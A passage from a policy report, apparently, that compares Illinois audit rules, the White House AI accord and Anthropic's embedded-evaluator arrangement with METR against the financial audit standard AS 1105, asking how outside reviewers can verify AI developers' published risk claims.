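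Other parts of the Act give the auditor a reason to check the numbers. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment results and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To decide whether the developer has complied, the auditor might need to compare the published results with the run log, and the log with other records.

However, the ban on false statements does not cover reasonable statements that the developer made in good faith. Suppose staff removed the 160 runs from the network test because they honestly and reasonably believed that the runs had crashed. The published success rate would be half the true one, but the developer might not have broken this rule. The auditor could then conclude that the developer had substantially complied with the Act, despite the wrong number. In a financial audit, a material error matters even if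 nobody intended it.

The Act gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make the audit hard to check later, because an auditor who could not copy any part of a log might have few working papers to show an inspector.

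Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the arrangement has the weakness that worries Brundage and the other researchers.

The auditor's report must describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Readers could then learn whether the auditor traced runs from billing records or only read documents the developer supplied, unless the developer redacted that part.

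Employees may also help reveal omissions. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that large developers must set up an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and give quarterly summaries to officers and directors. An engineer could report that a colleague deleted some test runs, which no sample from the remaining log would show. According to Rewind 93.5, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

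A federal law could replace much of this. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead if the state considers it equivalent. Among other conditions, the federal law must require independent audits at least as strictly as Illinois does. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

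### The White House accord

For the time being, the main federal initiative is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

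- use internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
- have an internal team check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended"
- appoint an independent committee of directors to oversee this work and receive reports on it.

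The third commitment is to what financial auditors call a test of controls. The companies did not promise to have anyone test their published results directly, as a financial auditor would usually also do.

If a developer intends its software to exclude every run longer than two hours, and the software does so, the control is operating "as intended" even if the excluded runs include most of the successful attacks. An auditor would need to check whether the rule was a good one, as well as whether the software followed it.

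The committee of directors resembles the one the SEC recommended after the McKesson & Robbins fraud, but the companies do not commit to letting it choose the auditors.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, an article about what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because two of the six companies could hire auditors who did very different amounts of work and both truthfully claim to have kept their promise.

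### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise earlier in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic offered these evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

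The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consulting company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, and Anthropic is paying for it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could lose the joint business as well as the evaluation contract if it published something that Anthropic disliked. The same concern has led financial regulators to restrict the consulting work that auditors do for their clients.

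By mid-October, METR had the strongest access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic could require narrowly defined redactions but could not veto METR's findings. METR could question the redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

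Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact their reports. METR is in the highest tier, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Because Anthropic could block an unfavourable review, the absence of one would be weak evidence that the chapter was sound.

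The terms for METR followed difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let reviewers publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

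Employee-level access could solve some of the problems in METR's earlier reviews. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI for records. An embedded evaluator who can open the run log directly can choose their own sample and look for records kept by other departments.

But METR's access is modelled on that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, so METR may miss what they miss. The people who wrote Anthropic's 2025 answer on training pressure made a mistake, and an evaluator who saw only what they had seen might have repeated it. The limit on architecture information could also leave METR unable to verify Anthropic's estimate of effective compute if much of a model's improvement came from a new design.

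In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Krell objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedures.

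Krell is probably right that six people cannot check everything, but they could still do a lot if they chose carefully what to check. Working full time, they would have nearly 11,000 hours a year, about half of what Price, Waterhouse spent on the 1937 audit of McKesson & Robbins. That audit showed that how auditors divide their time matters too. For METR, a few days comparing billing records with a run log might be more useful than months of reading safety documents.

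METR's November assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, but it began in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, so it isn't a reliable test of them. Future redactions will show how narrow Anthropic's categories are in practice.

### AS 1105 and the AI reviews compared

The table below compares the main requirements of AS 1105 with what outside reviewers of AI developers had obtained by November 2026. The comparison is this report's own, not the PCAOB's or METR's, and AS 1105 does not apply to these reviews.

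| What AS 1105 requires of a financial auditor | What reviewers of AI developers have obtained |
|---|---|
| Test the accuracy of company-produced information, or the controls over it | METR compared some of Anthropic's statements with the evidence behind them, but saw only summaries of the follow-up to the staff survey |
| Test its completeness, or the controls over it | At OpenAI, investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to transcripts; no comparable test of the runs behind an evaluation report has come to light |
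| Evaluate whether it is precise and detailed enough | METR objected that the survey's lowest answer, "<50%", could not support a claim of very low risk |
| Consider whether the company has changed documents from outside | METR spoke directly to Apollo Research, but only about Apollo's own tests |
| Evaluate the data, assumptions and methods of the company's specialists | Anthropic explained how it estimated effective compute, but METR could not directly verify the estimates |
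| Resolve disagreements between pieces of evidence | Anthropic found errors in its answer on training pressure and its summary of the survey after METR asked for details |
| Obtain more than the answers of company staff | METR relied on written answers for some important facts in 2025; its employee-level access at Anthropic now gives it a way to check more of them |
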